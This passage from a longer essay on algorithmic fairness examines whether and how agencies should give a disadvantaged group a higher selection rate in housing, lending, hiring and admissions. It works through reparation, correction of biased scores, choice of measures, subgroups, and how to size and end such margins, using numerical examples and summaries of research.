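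This approach has two advantages over a margin in approvals. The government bears the burden instead of the applicants whom a lender would otherwise have approved, and the borrower ends up with more wealth instead of just more debt. The history that So and colleagues recount shows why the second advantage matters. After 1968 Black buyers could get federally insured mortgages, but often on predatory terms and for run-down homes in segregated areas. Subprime lending followed, and the 2008 crash left the gap in home ownership wider than it had been in the 1960s. A lender could meet a margin in approval rates by making loans like those. A margin in outcome rates, such as the share of applicants who still own their home five years later, would come much closer to what repair requires.

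Algorithmic reparation comes closer to supporting a margin. Davis, Williams and Yang (2021), in *Algorithmic Reparation*, argue that designers of decision systems should aim for redress instead of parity and direct resources to people from whom institutions have systematically withheld them. One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon built in 2014. It learned from ten years of the company's mostly male hiring and marked down applications that mentioned a women's college. Amazon tried to remove the signs of gender from the data and eventually abandoned the tool. Davis, Williams and Yang would instead have the tool take gender into account and raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. If that proved impossible, they would not use machine learning for hiring at all.

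Davis, Williams and Yang also reply to the objection about who bears the burden. They argue that much injustice spreads through policies, institutions and everyday attitudes, so it doesn't fit the cases in which courts normally award reparations, where an identifiable culprit has harmed an identifiable victim. They conclude that redress should be built into the systems that now distribute opportunities, which otherwise tend to make existing inequalities worse.

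A duty to reduce such inequalities plausibly doesn't require a culprit, but without a particular wrong there is no particular damage to measure, and so no way to calculate the size of the debt. Lambrecht's distinction raises another difficulty. If the reason for acting is that the present distribution is unfair, that reason would exist whatever had caused the unfairness, so the remedy isn't really reparation for the past. A poor applicant in C would then seem to have the same claim as an equally poor applicant in D. Defenders could answer that the history still helps to identify which gaps are unfair. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what "reparations" means, and people who favour algorithmic reparation may well have different goals. Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, have since extended the proposal into a general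 case for replacing fairness with redress.

The examples in *Algorithmic Reparation* show which way scores should move, but not how far or for how long. Repair does have a stopping point, because once the gap has closed there is nothing left to repair. Goldman's account of fair hiring also makes preferences temporary. He argued that rational people would agree to give jobs to the most competent, but that an employer may break this rule in the short run if doing so makes opportunities more equal, so that the rule produces fairer results later. On his account, a preference that didn't help the rule produce fairer results would be unjustified.

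Closing the gap could take a very long time. Research cited by So and colleagues found that the racial wealth gap had almost stopped narrowing by 1950, and that even a large one-off payment might not close it because the groups accumulate wealth at different rates. It is also hard for one agency to work out its share. If a lender, a university and a housing agency each chose a margin big enough to close the whole gap alone, together they would overshoot. The aim of repair therefore supports favouring the disadvantaged group until the gap closes, but the size of the margin has to be determined in another way, such as through simulations of reparative lending.

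### Correction

James Rachels argued in 1978 that some white applicants have better qualifications only because they haven't faced the obstacles that their Black competitors have. Wijesundara likewise argues in *Reconciling Concern for Fair Equality of Opportunity and Strong Affirmative Action* that systemic racism distorts what institutions count as merit, partly by depriving people of the resources they need to develop their abilities.

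Such arguments can combine two claims. Suppose an applicant who went to a bad school scores 60 on a test. The test may be inaccurate, and the applicant can already do the work as well as someone who scored 70. Or the test may be accurate, but the applicant *would* have scored 70 after a better education. Only the first possibility supports correction. The second may be a good reason for a preference, but as compensation or repair, since the institution would be choosing someone who is currently less able to do the work. Amazon's tool is a clear case for correction, because going to a women's college doesn't make anyone a worse engineer.

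If a higher rate for D corrects an error in the scores, the objections about who gains and who loses largely don't apply, because accurate scores would have selected the extra people from D anyway and the people in C who miss out had no better claim. This makes correction the least controversial argument for a higher rate, provided that the error is real and the agency knows its size.

The table again uses the housing example, where estimates go up to 1 in C but only 0.8 in D, with the assumption that every estimate in D is too low by the same percentage. The agency corrects the estimates and then uses one cut-off for everybody.

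| Error in D's estimates | r_C | r_D | r_D − r_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 20.5% | −15.9 points |
| 10% too low | 33.3% | 25% | −8.3 points |
| 20% too low | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 25.6% too low | 28% | 33% | +5 points |
| 30% too low | 26.3% | 35.5% | +9.2 points |

If the estimates for D are slightly too low, correcting them still leaves D's rate below C's, and if they are 20% too low, correcting them makes the two rates equal. D's rate ends up five points above C's if the estimates are about a quarter too low, in which case people in D would gain more from a place, on average, than people in C. Many people who say that scores are biased against D probably believe something weaker. Their view supports raising D's rate, but not necessarily above C's.

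An agency that knows the size of the error should correct the scores directly, because a margin gives the right answer for only one set of applicants. If next year's applicants in D have less need, accurate scoring would select fewer of them, while the margin would still require a five-point lead. The error may also vary from person to person. Sher objected to blanket preferences because applicants' backgrounds differ too much for one adjustment to suit them all. A margin gives the extra places to the people in D with the highest recorded scores, who may not be those whose scores are most inaccurate.

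An agency can check whether D's scores are too low by comparing people in D and C who had the same score and got a place. If those in D then do better, their scores were probably too low. But the record of how people do may also be biased. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk label were equally likely to reoffend, which suggests that the label meant the same thing for both. Davis, Williams and Yang respond that police disproportionately target poor Black communities, so the records used to check the predictions overstate the difference in offending. If they are right, the company's comparison can't establish whether the label meant the same thing for both groups,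 and neither side can use those records to work out how large the correction should be.

Sometimes the inaccurate judgements come from an institution that won't change. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers set hiring goals by predicting how many women and minorities they would select if they weren't discriminating. In the 1970s, courts and government agencies required some employers, including AT&T and the Alabama Highway Patrol, to hire set numbers for a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the purpose was to prevent continuing discrimination, not to compensate for the past. Courts expected employers to adapt once the new workers were in place. A temporary margin could likewise prevent continuing discrimination at an agency whose staff keep underrating people in D. Its target should be the rates that unbiased staff would produce, which would put D ahead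 only if D's applicants have the stronger claims.

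## Choosing the groups and the quantity to compare

Before an agency sets the size of a margin, it has to decide what to compare. The disadvantaged group, D, could lead in the share of people who get a place, the share who end up well, or how much people gain from where they started. The agency also has to decide who belongs to D and whether one lead for the whole group is enough. These choices can matter more than the size of the margin, because a five-point lead may change almost nothing on one measure and be impossible on another.

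### Places, gains and outcomes

Suppose the same housing agency, with 300 places for 600 applicants in C and 400 in D, now tracks who has a home two years later. It classes 150 applicants in C and 300 in D as high-risk. Without a place, a high-risk applicant has a 20% chance of having a home in two years, and anyone else has a 60% chance. So if nobody received a place, 50% of C and 30% of D would have a home. A place raises anyone's chance by 30 percentage points. A group's average gain is its outcome rate minus the rate it would have had without any places.

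| Rule | Places to C | Places to D | r_C | r_D | u_C | u_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | 180 | 120 | 30% | 30% | 59% | 39% |
| Five-point lead in selection | 168 | 132 | 28% | 33% | 58.4% | 39.9% |
| Five-point lead in average gain | 140 | 160 | 23.3% | 40% | 57% | 42% |
| High-risk applicants first | 100 | 200 | 16.7% | 50% | 55% | 45% |
| Equal outcome rates | 20 | 280 | 3.3% | 70% | 51% | 51% |
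| Every place to D | 0 | 300 | 0% | 75% | 50% | 52.5% |

The total good is the same in every row, with 510 applicants in a home after two years. The five-point lead in selection raises D's outcome rate by less than a point and leaves D more than 18 points behind. A five-point lead in outcomes isn't possible, because the agency would need 334 places and would have to give them all to D.

Jo and colleagues prove that equal selection rates and equal outcome rates are compatible only in special cases. A group's outcome rate is u = b + r × g, where b is the share who would do well without a place, r is the selection rate, and g is the average gain from a place. If r is the same for both groups, their outcome rates are equal only if r × (g_D − g_C) = b_C − b_D. Here b_C − b_D is 20 points and r is 30%, so a place would have to add 67 points more for someone in D than for someone in C. The agency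 controls neither b nor g, so this equation is unlikely to hold.

Helping the most vulnerable people first doesn't remove the conflict, even if the risk scores are accurate. In the table, that policy treats people at equal risk alike, so two-thirds of the high-risk applicants in each group get a place. D's selection rate is 33 points higher, but its outcomes are still ten points worse. Jo and colleagues show that an agency that uses group membership as well as risk can narrow the gap in outcomes at least as much, and often more.

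The conflict is between two equality requirements, and one-sided rules are easier to combine. The policy that equalises outcomes also satisfies a zero-margin rule for selection, since it puts D far ahead on selection. Jo and colleagues mention that an agency could change their outcome rule to give a historically marginalised group the higher chance of success, but they prove results only for equality.

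Tang and colleagues tested policies on Los Angeles housing records and found that requiring equality by race, in either places or outcomes, reduced the overall benefit very little. *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (2022) reports similarly small reductions for equal outcomes by race and by age. The project's community advisers, who included housing providers and people who had been homeless, wanted special accommodation for historically disadvantaged people. A positive margin requires more than equality, so it could reduce the benefit more than these results suggest.

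The agency also has to decide whom to count and at what stage. Caseworkers in Los Angeles described many Black people whom the system had recommended for housing but no landlord would accept. A margin measured in recommendations would not reflect these rejections.

Outcome rates can likewise cover all applicants or only those who get a place, and the second version is easy to manipulate. Under equal selection rates, the agency could give D's 120 places to its 100 lower-risk applicants and 20 high-risk ones. Of those 120 people, 83% would have a home two years later, compared with 80% of the people in a typical selection from C. D would seem to be ahead, but its outcome rate across all applicants would still be 39%, and 280 of its 300 high-risk applicants would not have got a place.

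### Improvement and regret

Measuring a gain requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change which group seems ahead. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) compares two measures for agencies that offer several services. *Improvement* is how much better a household does than it would have with the service that helps it least, and *regret* is how much worse it does than it would have with the service that helps it most.

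The researchers used records of 3,375 homeless households in one metropolitan area from 2007 to 2014. Each household had received transitional housing (up to two years, with intensive support), rapid rehousing (a rental for six months) or emergency shelter. An earlier team had estimated each household's chance of staying out of the homelessness system for two years under each service.

For any household, improvement plus regret equals the difference between its best and worst service. That difference averaged seven points for households without children and four for households with children. In the actual assignments, households without children had 1.3 points more improvement and 1.6 points more regret. These two gaps must add up to about three points under any assignment, so the groups could not have been equal on both measures. Black men similarly had two points more improvement than white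 men but 0.9 points more regret, so the same records could be used to argue that the system favoured Black men or that it shortchanged them.

Mashiat and colleagues studied equality, but their theorem also applies to margins. D's lead on improvement always equals its lead on regret plus the difference in what the services could do for the two groups. If D has more to gain from the right service, a given margin is therefore harder to meet on regret than on improvement. For Black men the difference was 2.9 points, so a one-point lead on regret would have required a 3.9-point lead on improvement.

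The comparison also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. An increase from 20% to 30% in one person's chance and from 60% to 70% in another's are both ten-point improvements, but the first is a 50% increase and the second a 17% increase. Mashiat and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that two groups' improvements generally can't be equal in both points and ratios.

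Counting places can also mislead when the places differ. In the records, transitional housing was the best service for 85% of households without children but only 16% of those with children, most of whom would have done better with rapid rehousing. Tang and colleagues' zero-margin rule applies separately to each type of housing, so if households with children were group D, it could put many of them in a service that suited them badly.

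### People who start unequal

Another approach is to compare totals, adding what people receive to what they already have. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, do this for individuals instead of groups. Under their first fairness test, nobody should prefer another person's total to their own after judging that person's items by their own valuation and ignoring one of them. Some way of handing out all the items always passes this test if everyone starts with nothing, but there may be none if people start unequal.

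In their example, one person (call her Ann) starts with 1 and values each of four identical items at 3. Ben starts with 10 and values each item at 10. If Ben gets an item, Ann has a complaint unless she gets the other three, which bring her to 10. But Ben then has 20 and values Ann's total at 1 + 20 = 21 even after ignoring one of her items, so he has a complaint. Giving Ann all four only makes his complaint stronger. They disagree because offsetting Ann's disadvantage takes three items by her valuation but only one by his.

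Boehmer and Kreisel therefore propose a weaker test that at least one allocation always passes. Before Ben compares, he sets aside the items that only make up for Ann's worse start, judged by the valuations of the people who started behind him. In a simple procedure that satisfies this test, the worst-off people choose items in turn until they reach the next person's starting level, and that person then joins in. Under this procedure, Ann takes three items and Ben takes the fourth.

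The procedure aims at equality, but an agency could give Ann a lead by adding that lead to Ben's recorded starting point. For a lead of three, the agency would record Ben's start as 13, and Ann would take all four items.

This only works if the agency can measure people's starting points on a common scale. Boehmer and Kreisel's example is ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that runs phone-based health programmes for new mothers. It can make a limited number of calls each week, and it wants different demographic groups to be equally engaged afterwards. Time spent on the programme is a natural common scale. A housing agency would find it harder to combine illness, debt and nights on the street into one starting score, and people could reasonably dispute the result.

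### When the agency knows less about one group

Some fairness rules send most of a scarce resource to the group the agency knows least about. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) simulates a predictor that picks out high-risk people more easily in one of two equally large groups. Suppose a clinic uses it to allocate 1,000 specialist appointments among 100,000 people, about 235 of whom have a rare condition that is equally common in both groups.

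| Rule | Appointments for the better-known group | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Find as many cases as possible | All | 16 |
| Proportional fairness | About half | 13 |
| Equal opportunity | Just over a quarter | 11 |

Equal opportunity requires the clinic to find the same share of cases in each group. Because the clinic finds fewer cases per appointment in the less-known group, it must give that group more appointments. A margin in that group's favour would shift even more appointments to it, and each extra case found there would take well over 100 appointments. A margin in selection rates doesn't have this effect, since it depends only on who gets an appointment.

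In extreme cases, a clinic following equal opportunity gives nearly all its appointments to people it knows almost nothing about and finds hardly any cases. Bachmat and Livni Navon offer two alternatives that limit the loss. Under proportional fairness, which for equal-sized groups maximises the product of their rates of cases found, the clinic always finds at least half as many cases as it could without a fairness rule. The other alternative compares the cases found in each group with the most the clinic could find by giving that group every appointment. It also guarantees half the maximum with two groups, but only a fifth with five. Neither guarantee applies when the rule requires a positive margin.

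The less-known group may not be disadvantaged in any other way. Bachmat and Livni Navon mention newly appointed researchers, whose prospects a funder can't predict as well as those of established ones. If the group is disadvantaged in other ways, better records might help its members more than requiring a margin in cases found.

### Several groups, and groups within groups

When there are several disadvantaged groups, the agency has to say whom each one must lead. Suppose D consists of two groups of 200, and C has 600 people. Requiring each disadvantaged group to lead C by five points is clear. If each must instead lead everyone else by five points, the comparison includes the other disadvantaged group, so both need to be about 6.7 points ahead of C. With 450 people in each disadvantaged group and only 100 in C, they would need to lead C by 27.5 points. If C had no applicants, each disadvantaged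 group would have to lead the other, which is impossible. Jo and colleagues add that a policy that ignores group membership may narrow one gap while widening another.

Pooling the groups avoids that problem, but one part of D may receive most of the benefit. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) analyse agencies that rank categories of people and serve each category in turn until the places run out. Even if everyone in a category has the same chance of a place, a group with few members in the top category gets few places. As places become scarcer, the ratio between two groups' rates can grow without limit.

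Suppose D has 200 men and 200 women, and the agency's top category, people who have slept outside for over a year, includes 90 of the men and 10 of the women. The five-point margin gives D 132 places. The agency serves the top category first and shares the other 32 places evenly among the rest of D. About 51% of the men and 15% of the women get a place. Women in D are then 13 points behind C, even though D as a whole leads C by 33% to 28%.

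If the agency has only 200 places, the men's rate is 41% and the women's is under 5%. With 50 places, the rates are 14% and under 2%. The gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to 13, but men are still nine times as likely as women to get a place. Moon and Guha therefore recommend looking at both the gap and the ratio. An agency could also reserve a fixed share of places for each category. This prevents the top category from taking every place, but each member's chances fall as their category grows.

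A floor within D is a more direct remedy. Requiring a selection rate of at least 25% for both men and women in D would move about 20 places from the men to the women without changing D's total.

The people who benefit may also be those who need help least. Jo and colleagues warn that equal rates by race can be met by giving places to the less vulnerable people within each race, and so can a margin. They suggest comparing people with similar risk scores. A margin could do this by requiring D to lead by five points among high-risk applicants. In the example, if only high-risk applicants got places, 68% of the high-risk applicants in D and 63% of those in C would get one. D's overall lead in selection would then be 35 points, because so many of its members are high-risk.

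### Small groups and minimal justice

An agency can't check every combination of characteristics. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 groups from six characteristics, including ethnic background with nine categories and nationality with twelve. With 1,000 applicants, most of these groups would be empty. Even a group of 20 is too small to test a five-point margin reliably, because chance alone will often move its selection rate by ten points.

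One response is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, which relaxes the rule for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this leaves some people with no protection. If the weighted gap may not exceed 1 percentage point, a group that makes up 2% of the population can be 50 points behind, and a group that makes up less than 1% can be any distance behind.

They argue that such weighting can violate a requirement they call *minimal justice*, under which the standard of fairness should not be lower for certain groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. This requires only that disadvantaged groups get at least equal weight, so it doesn't support a positive margin. It may even count against one, because a margin for D means accepting a lower rate for everyone in C, and C may include people who face another kind of discrimination, such as disabled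 people. An agency that wants to meet the requirement has to check how these people fare as well.

Himmelreich and colleagues prefer a floor that is the same for every group and allows for chance. In an optimistic version, a system is presumed fair until the data show that some group is below the floor. With a floor of 70%, a group of 1,000 fails at 67%, but a group of 50 passes at 60%. In a pessimistic version, the system is presumed unfair until the data show that every group meets the floor, so the group of 50 would need about 80% to pass. The optimistic version could tempt an agency to avoid collecting data on small groups, although in the researchers' experiments more data usually improved the results under both versions.

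In small groups, a margin is harder to check than a floor because it depends on two uncertain rates instead of one. The most workable design is probably a margin for D as a whole, with a floor for smaller groups inside both D and C.

### What a complete specification states

Two agencies that promise D "a five-point lead" may mean very different things. The table lists what a specification has to settle, with example answers for the housing agency. People disagree about who counts as marginalised, so the agency should also publish its reasons for choosing the groups.

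| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Having a home 24 months after applying |
| People counted | All eligible applicants, whether or not they get a place |
| Baseline, if the quantity is a gain | Estimated chance of having a home without a place |
| Unit | Percentage points, with the ratio also published |
| Membership of D and C | Applicants' own answers on the form, with a stated rule for people who fit both groups or neither |
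| Comparison | D against C, not against all other applicants |
| Adjustment for need | None, or a separate comparison at each risk level |
| Groups within D and C | The same floor for every group of at least 100 applicants, with several years' data combined for smaller ones |
| Use of resources | Every place filled, with the most good overall among the allocations that meet the margin |
| Size and duration | A number, the evidence for it (such as a measured outcome gap) and a date for review |

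## Setting the size and duration of the margin

An agency that promises group D a lead has to say how large the lead will be and when it will end. A round number such as five points is hard to defend, because nobody can explain why it isn't three or eight. A better method is to choose the result the agency wants D to reach and work out which selection rates would produce it.

### Deriving a margin from a gap in results

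Suppose the housing agency has 300 places for 600 applicants in C and 400 in D. With a place, 75% of people in C and 60% of people in D succeed, for example by still having a home two years later. Nobody succeeds without a place. If the agency selects 30% of each group, 22.5% of C and 18% of D succeed.

For the two groups to succeed at equal rates, 0.75 × r_C must equal 0.6 × r_D, so r_D = 1.25 × r_C. Filling all 300 places requires 600r_C + 400 × 1.25r_C = 300, which gives r_C = 27.3% and r_D = 34.1%. With this margin of 6.8 points in places, about 20.5% of each group succeeds. Anyone who thinks the agency should aim for equal results therefore has to accept the margin in places, along with a slightly lower total (two or three fewer successes out of 207).

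The right margin depends heavily on the success rates. It should be 4.3 points if D's true rate is 65%, and 9.5 points if it is 55%. The agency sees results for fewer than 140 people in D in one year, so chance alone could easily produce an error of that size in the estimated rate. The agency should combine several years of records before setting the margin.

The derived margin can also be much larger than anyone would accept. In the earlier example, 50% of C and 30% of D would have a home without help, and a place raises anyone's chance by 30 percentage points. Equal results would then require a margin of about 67 points. The agency could aim only to narrow the gap in results from 20 points to 15, but that would still require a margin of nearly 17 points.

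Sometimes no selection rate is high enough to close the gap between groups. Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, imagine a university that admits 80% of a standard group, and 90% of those admitted complete their degrees. In the protected group, only 70% of those admitted complete theirs. A completed degree is worth 170,000, and every other result is worth nothing. With equal admission rates, the standard group is ahead by 27,200 per applicant. To close that gap, the university would have to admit 102.9% of the protected group. Admitting the whole group would still leave a gap of 3,400 per applicant.

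The gap can be closed if the number of places is fixed, because every extra place for the protected group then comes from the standard group. With 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them in the protected group, Fadina and Schmidt find that the benefits are equal when the university admits about 97.3% of the protected group and 75.7% of the standard group, a margin of 21.6 points. This assumes that 70% of the protected group's students would still graduate with almost all of its applicants admitted. If the extra students were less likely to graduate, admitting 97.3% would not be enough to equalize the benefits.

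Fadina and Schmidt also consider students who drop out owing 60,000. The fixed number of places then no longer helps, because even if the university admits all 250 protected applicants, their average benefit is 101,000, compared with 110,250 in the standard group. The university therefore also has to raise completion rates. Similarly, the housing agency would need no margin if better support raised D's success rate to 75%.

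These calculations are easy to get wrong, as another of Fadina and Schmidt's examples shows. A lender accepts 80% of each group for a mortgage, and 95% of the standard group's borrowers repay, compared with 90% of the protected group's. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that cutting the protected group's acceptance rate to 60% would make the benefits equal. But they still count 72% of the group as getting a mortgage and repaying it, which is impossible if only 60% get one. On their figures, the acceptance rate should rise to 85.7%, a margin of 5.7 points.

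### Simulating repair

If the aim is to repair a gap in wealth, the agency needs a model of how its decisions affect wealth. To produce the estimates above of the help that rejected Black mortgage applicants would need, So and colleagues built part of such a model. They left race out of its data because lenders generally can't use it, and looked for changes in two ratios that would reverse each refusal: the loan relative to the home's value, and monthly debts relative to income. For example, a buyer with $15,000 towards a $100,000 home needs to borrow 85% of its value. If the model would approve a loan of 80%, the buyer needs $5,000 in help.

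For conventional loans, the total was $891 million in down payments plus $3.6 million a month towards debts. Federally insured loans require a down payment of only 3.5%, so larger down payments didn't reverse any refusals. Help with debts reversed 45,055 of 52,973 refusals, at an average of $578 a month each. The form of help therefore greatly affects how many refusals it reverses. In Evanston's county, $25,000 spent on two years of debt payments would reverse 67% of refusals for insured loans, while the same sum spent on down payments would reverse only 27% of refusals for conventional loans.

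An agency could convert the budget from this kind of study into a margin. Suppose a lender approves 85% of C and 70% of D. If help reversed 93% of D's refusals, as it did for conventional loans in the study, D's approval rate would rise to about 98%, a lead of 13 points. That figure would be very rough because the records contain no credit scores, lenders use different models, and the study covers only people who applied. The study also doesn't track whether borrowers keep up their payments.

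So and D'Ignazio (2023), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, simulated the effect on wealth itself of special purpose credit programmes, which are US lending schemes for people whom ordinary lending serves badly. They found that race-conscious programmes aimed at individuals, if available nationally, would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as other existing types. If the effect is proportional to spending, a race-neutral programme would need two to three times the budget to do the same.

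This is good evidence for naming the group when the aim is to close a racial gap, but weaker evidence about which programme does the most good. Helping a poor white family does nothing to close that gap, but a prioritarian would still count it as a benefit.

### When a larger margin harms the group

Like the cancer drug discussed earlier, a loan can leave the people who get it worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a cut-off. In the paper's simulation, borrowers who repay gain 75 points, those who default lose 150, and people who don't get a loan keep the same score. A loan therefore raises someone's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. As the bank lends to more of a group, it reaches people less likely to repay, so the group's average score rises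 at first and then falls.

The bank's own cut-off is usually stricter, because a default costs it more than a repaid loan earns. If the loss is four times the profit, the bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If it is ten times the profit, the cut-off is 91%.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal lending rates for Black and white people lowered the Black group's average score when the loss was four times the profit, but not when it was ten times the profit, because a more cautious bank lends less to everybody. Equalising lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average score in either case. The danger is greatest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets the common rate mainly to suit the other group.

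Liu and colleagues didn't test positive margins, but their model implies that requiring a margin never reduces lending to the disadvantaged group compared with parity. Where parity already lowers that group's average score, a margin lowers it at least as much.

The table applies their score changes to an invented lender with the 80% cut-off. Chances of repaying are spread evenly from 60% to 100% in C and from 20% to 100% in D. With no rule, the lender lends to 50% of C and 25% of D. To meet a rule, it keeps C's rate at 50% and lends to more people in D.

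| Share of D with loans | r_D − r_C | Average change in D's credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −25 points | +13.1 |
| 41.7% | −8.3 points | +15.6 |
| 50% | 0 | +15.0 |
| 55% | +5 points | +14.0 |
| 60% | +10 points | +12.6 |
| 90% | +40 points | −5.4 |

The best rate for D is lower than C's. A five-point margin is still better for D than no rule, but a ten-point margin is worse. Some individuals also lose even when the average improves. Under the five-point margin, about 13% of D get loans that they have less than a two-thirds chance of repaying, so they can expect their scores to fall. A lender that wants to avoid such loans can't give D any lead.

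A larger margin may be safe if the scores understate how likely people in D are to repay. Liu and colleagues show that a bank using such scores lends too little to D, which widens the range in which fairness rules help. They also suggest that the bank could choose the lending rate that raises D's average score most, without comparing D to C, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the table, that rate is 41.7%, if the bank can afford it. This rule is better than a margin if the bank can predict the effects of loans accurately, but otherwise it may lend to the wrong people.

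Another option is to make failure less harmful. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang, 2024) discusses softening the effect of a late payment on credit scores and letting borrowers in difficulty postpone payments. This can change how large a margin should be. If a default in the table's example took away 75 points instead of 150, a loan would be worth having for anyone with at least an even chance of repaying. The best rate for D would then be 62.5%, which is 12.5 percentage points *above* C's.

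### Effects on incentives

In hiring and university admissions, a margin may also affect how much people prepare. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2018) restates the best-known version of this argument, which the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed. In this argument, an employer can't see whether applicants have trained for a job and relies on an imperfect test. People train if the cost of training is less than the value of the job times the resulting increase in their chance of getting it.

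Suppose 80% of trained applicants pass the test and 30% of untrained ones do, so training raises the chance of passing by 50 percentage points. The employer believes that few people in the disadvantaged group, D, have trained, but must hire from both groups at the same rate. It therefore lowers D's pass mark until 95% of D's trained applicants and 70% of its untrained ones pass. Training now adds only 25 points, so fewer people in D train, which confirms the employer's belief. Hiring rates can stay equal indefinitely while skills remain unequal. A margin in D's favor might require an even lower pass mark.

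Lowering the pass mark can also encourage people to train. If D's pass mark is so high that only 20% of trained and 5% of untrained applicants pass, training raises the chance of passing by just 15 percentage points, and a lower mark would make it more worthwhile. A small margin could therefore strengthen the incentive to train, even if a large one might weaken it. Coate and Loury show that equal hiring rates can discourage training, not that they typically do. An employer could check the margin's effect by tracking how many applicants from D are trained, before and after introducing it.

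A single pass mark for everyone doesn't guarantee equal incentives either, because the test may be less accurate for one group. Komiyama and Shimao find that incentives are equal if both groups have the same pass rate for trained applicants and the same pass rate for untrained applicants. But when they compared rules using real data, this rule produced the lowest total welfare. The incentive problem matters much less for housing, where the agency selects people for need instead of skill.

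### Points or ratios

An agency could promise D a selection rate 6.8 points higher than C's or one 1.25 times as high. The two promises are equivalent in the first example, but they produce different selection rates when the number of places changes. The table shows the share of each group that succeeds.

| Places | 6.8-point margin: C | 6.8-point margin: D | Ratio of 1.25: both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
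| 100 | 5.5% | 8.5% | 6.8% |
| 300 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 600 | 43.0% | 38.5% | 40.9% |

The ratio keeps results equal, while the fixed number of points gives D too much when places are scarce and too little when they are plentiful. With fewer than 28 places, the agency couldn't meet the 6.8-point margin even if it gave D every place. The ratio also becomes impossible to meet once C's rate passes 80%, because D's rate would have to exceed 100%.

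Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to use differences. Their example is a tool that wrongly labels 2% of Black defendants and 1% of white defendants high-risk. The difference is one percentage point, but Black defendants are twice as likely to be mislabeled. Yeh and colleagues also asked five teams of researchers why they had used differences, and all five said that earlier papers had done so.

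Their analysis concerns limits on gaps, and part of it reverses for a required lead. The relative gap is the gap in points divided by the larger rate, so it is never smaller than the gap in points. A 5% limit on the relative gap is therefore stricter than a five-point limit, but a 5% relative lead is easier to achieve than a five-point lead. For example, if D's selection rate is 2%, a 5% relative lead is a tenth of a point.

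The reason for the margin should decide whether it is set as a ratio or in points. A ratio is right when the margin makes up for a lower success rate per place and nobody succeeds without a place. Points are right when D starts further behind but gains as much from each place as C does. In the example that required a 67-point margin, the margin stays the same however many places there are, provided there are enough to meet it. Yeh and colleagues advise anyone who uses differences to report the ratio as well, which would also help applicants understand what a margin means for them.

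### When the margin should shrink or end

Whether or not the law requires an end date, the agency needs one if its reason for the margin is temporary. It should look at the success rate per place, recalculate the margin as that rate changes, and end the margin when the rates for C and D are the same. Equal results between the groups are a poor test for ending the margin, because the margin itself makes them equal. In the first example, equal shares of C and D succeed from the first year, but if the agency then dropped the margin and went back to equal selection rates, the gap of 4.5 points would return immediately.

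A margin that clears a fixed debt is simpler, because it ends when the debt is cleared. A five-point margin clears the debt of 120 places in ten rounds, and a ten-point margin would clear it in five. The faster schedule suits people who have already waited a long time, but it doubles the burden on each round's applicants in C.

If the margin is meant for repair, its end date depends on how quickly the gap closes. In the earlier example, 60% of C and 40% of D own homes, the groups are the same size, and each round of a programme provides homes for a tenth of the people still without one. The table compares equal rates, a fixed five-point margin, and a margin that starts at five points and stays at a quarter of the remaining gap.

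| Rule | Gap after 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 13.1 points | 8.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Fixed five-point margin | 6.0 points | D ahead by 0.8 | D ahead by 3.7 |
| Margin of a quarter of the gap | 8.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.0 points |

The fixed margin should end after seven or eight rounds, because continuing it creates a gap in the other direction. The shrinking margin never overshoots, but it takes longer. An agency could combine the two by keeping the margin at five points until the gap is small and then reducing it.

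These figures assume that nothing else affects home ownership. If outside forces such as the unequal rates of wealth accumulation that So and colleagues point to keep widening the gap, a shrinking margin will stop making progress before the gap closes, and D may fall behind again after any margin that ends on a fixed date.

Zhang models one way this can happen, with a lender that uses one cut-off for everybody. In each round, borrowers who pay on time become more likely to repay in future, those who pay late become less likely to, and people without loans stay the same. If C starts with better chances of repaying throughout the range, C's average improves at least as much as D's in each round, wherever the lender sets the cut-off (as long as nobody's chance reaches 0% or 100%). A margin normally needs separate cut-offs, so this result doesn't rule out progress while the margin lasts. But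 it suggests that returning to a single cut-off too early could make the gap grow.

Zhang also simulated 20 rounds of lending using mortgage data from Massachusetts. When borrowers lost less by paying late than they gained by paying on time, both groups became almost certain to repay without any intervention. When they lost more by paying late and policymakers could reduce that loss substantially, the best policy was to reduce it for everyone. In simulations with invented populations, a large reduction for the disadvantaged group alone could put that group ahead. These were all one-off changes, and Zhang leaves policies that adjust over time to future research.

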